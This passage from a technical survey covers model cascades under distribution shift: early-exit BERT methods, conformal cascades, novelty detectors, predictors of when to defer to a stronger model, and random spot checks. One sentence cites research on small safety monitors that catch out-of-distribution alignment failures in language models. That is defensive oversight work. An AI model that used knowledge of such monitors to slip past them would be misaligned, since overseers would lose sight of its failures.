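Two methods work without new labels. Both use a version of BERT that can answer from an early layer when its confidence passes a threshold, which works like a cascade inside one network. *CEEBERT* (2024) relearns the threshold while processing data from the new domain. *DAdEE* (2024) keeps the old threshold and trains the network to produce similar features for both domains. These methods suit known classes in a new setting, like the infrared cat. Aligning the features could backfire with new classes. If the new data include foxes, for example, the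 training may make their features more like those of pets.

*Conformal Cascade* (2026) replaces the confidence threshold with a set of plausible answers. It uses labeled examples to calibrate the set so that it contains the right answer with a chosen probability, such as 90%. The cascade accepts the small model's answer if the set has only one member and defers otherwise. The guarantee requires new inputs to come from the same source as the labeled ones, and it has no meaning for an input with no correct label. For example, if "fox" is not one of the labels and the set for a fox contains only "dog", the cascade still accepts "dog".

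### Adding a novelty detector

A cascade can defer an input if the student's confidence is low or if a separate detector flags the input's features as unusual. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) found that a small safety monitor for language models with a novelty detector caught more unforeseen failures than a monitor 20 times larger without one.

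A detector is the most direct remedy when the student confidently misclassifies a fox as a dog, because it doesn't depend on the student's confidence in "dog". An engineer can set its threshold using only familiar data. In the worked example, flagging the most unusual 5% of the 9,900 familiar inputs would add at most 495 deferrals. The student could have answered some of those inputs correctly.

The student's features still limit the detector, as the smallest DINOv3 model's weak near-OOD results showed. If those features don't separate foxes from dogs, the student needs different training. One option is to train it on unlabeled pictures of other animals using Gatekeeper's penalty for wrong answers, which amounts to outlier exposure.

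### Using signals from the stronger model

A cascade can also try to predict the stronger model's advantage without running it. Jitkrittum and colleagues trained a small network on held-out data to predict, from the student's probabilities, when the student would be wrong and the stronger model right. They evaluated this rule with CIFAR-100 classifiers trained on 500 images of some classes and only 50 of the others, then tested on equal numbers of images from every class. The more uneven the training data, the more the rule improved on using the student's confidence alone, because the stronger model handled the rare classes better. In another test, the small network overfitted its training data. They left unfamiliar classes to future work.

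Warren and Dras (2025), in *Bi-directional Model Cascading with Proxy Confidence*, use a tiny language model to predict from the question how confident the large model would be. They combine this prediction with a record of how the small model's answer developed through its layers. In a cascade from Llama 2 13B to Llama 2 70B, the method reduced deferrals by up to 42.5%. Bouchard's results for scores trained to predict the benefit of deferral were mixed. One such score, based on features of the prompt and response, was the best of nine on three benchmarks and the worst on MMLU.

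All these predictors learn from past inputs, so a new kind of input can cause errors in them as well as in the student. *From Deferral to Learning* (2025) updates the system continuously by giving the student strategies that the strong model used on earlier questions. But if those strategies come only from deferred questions, the system learns nothing from the questions that the student answered confidently but wrongly.

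Random checks of the kept answers don't have this blind spot, but they detect broad shifts much better than rare inputs. Suppose the cascade with a budget of 1,000 deferrals keeps 9,000 inputs, 30 of them unfamiliar, and the stronger model checks a random 1% of them. Those 90 checks would include an unfamiliar input less than a third of the time. But if a fogged lens cut the student's accuracy on kept images from 95% to 80%, a reliable stronger model would disagree with about 18 of the 90 answers instead of four or five. An operator could then clean the lens or have the student keep fewer answers. If the fog had also ruined the stronger model's accuracy, as noise did on CIFAR-100, the disagreements would still be a warning, but sending that model more images would not help.
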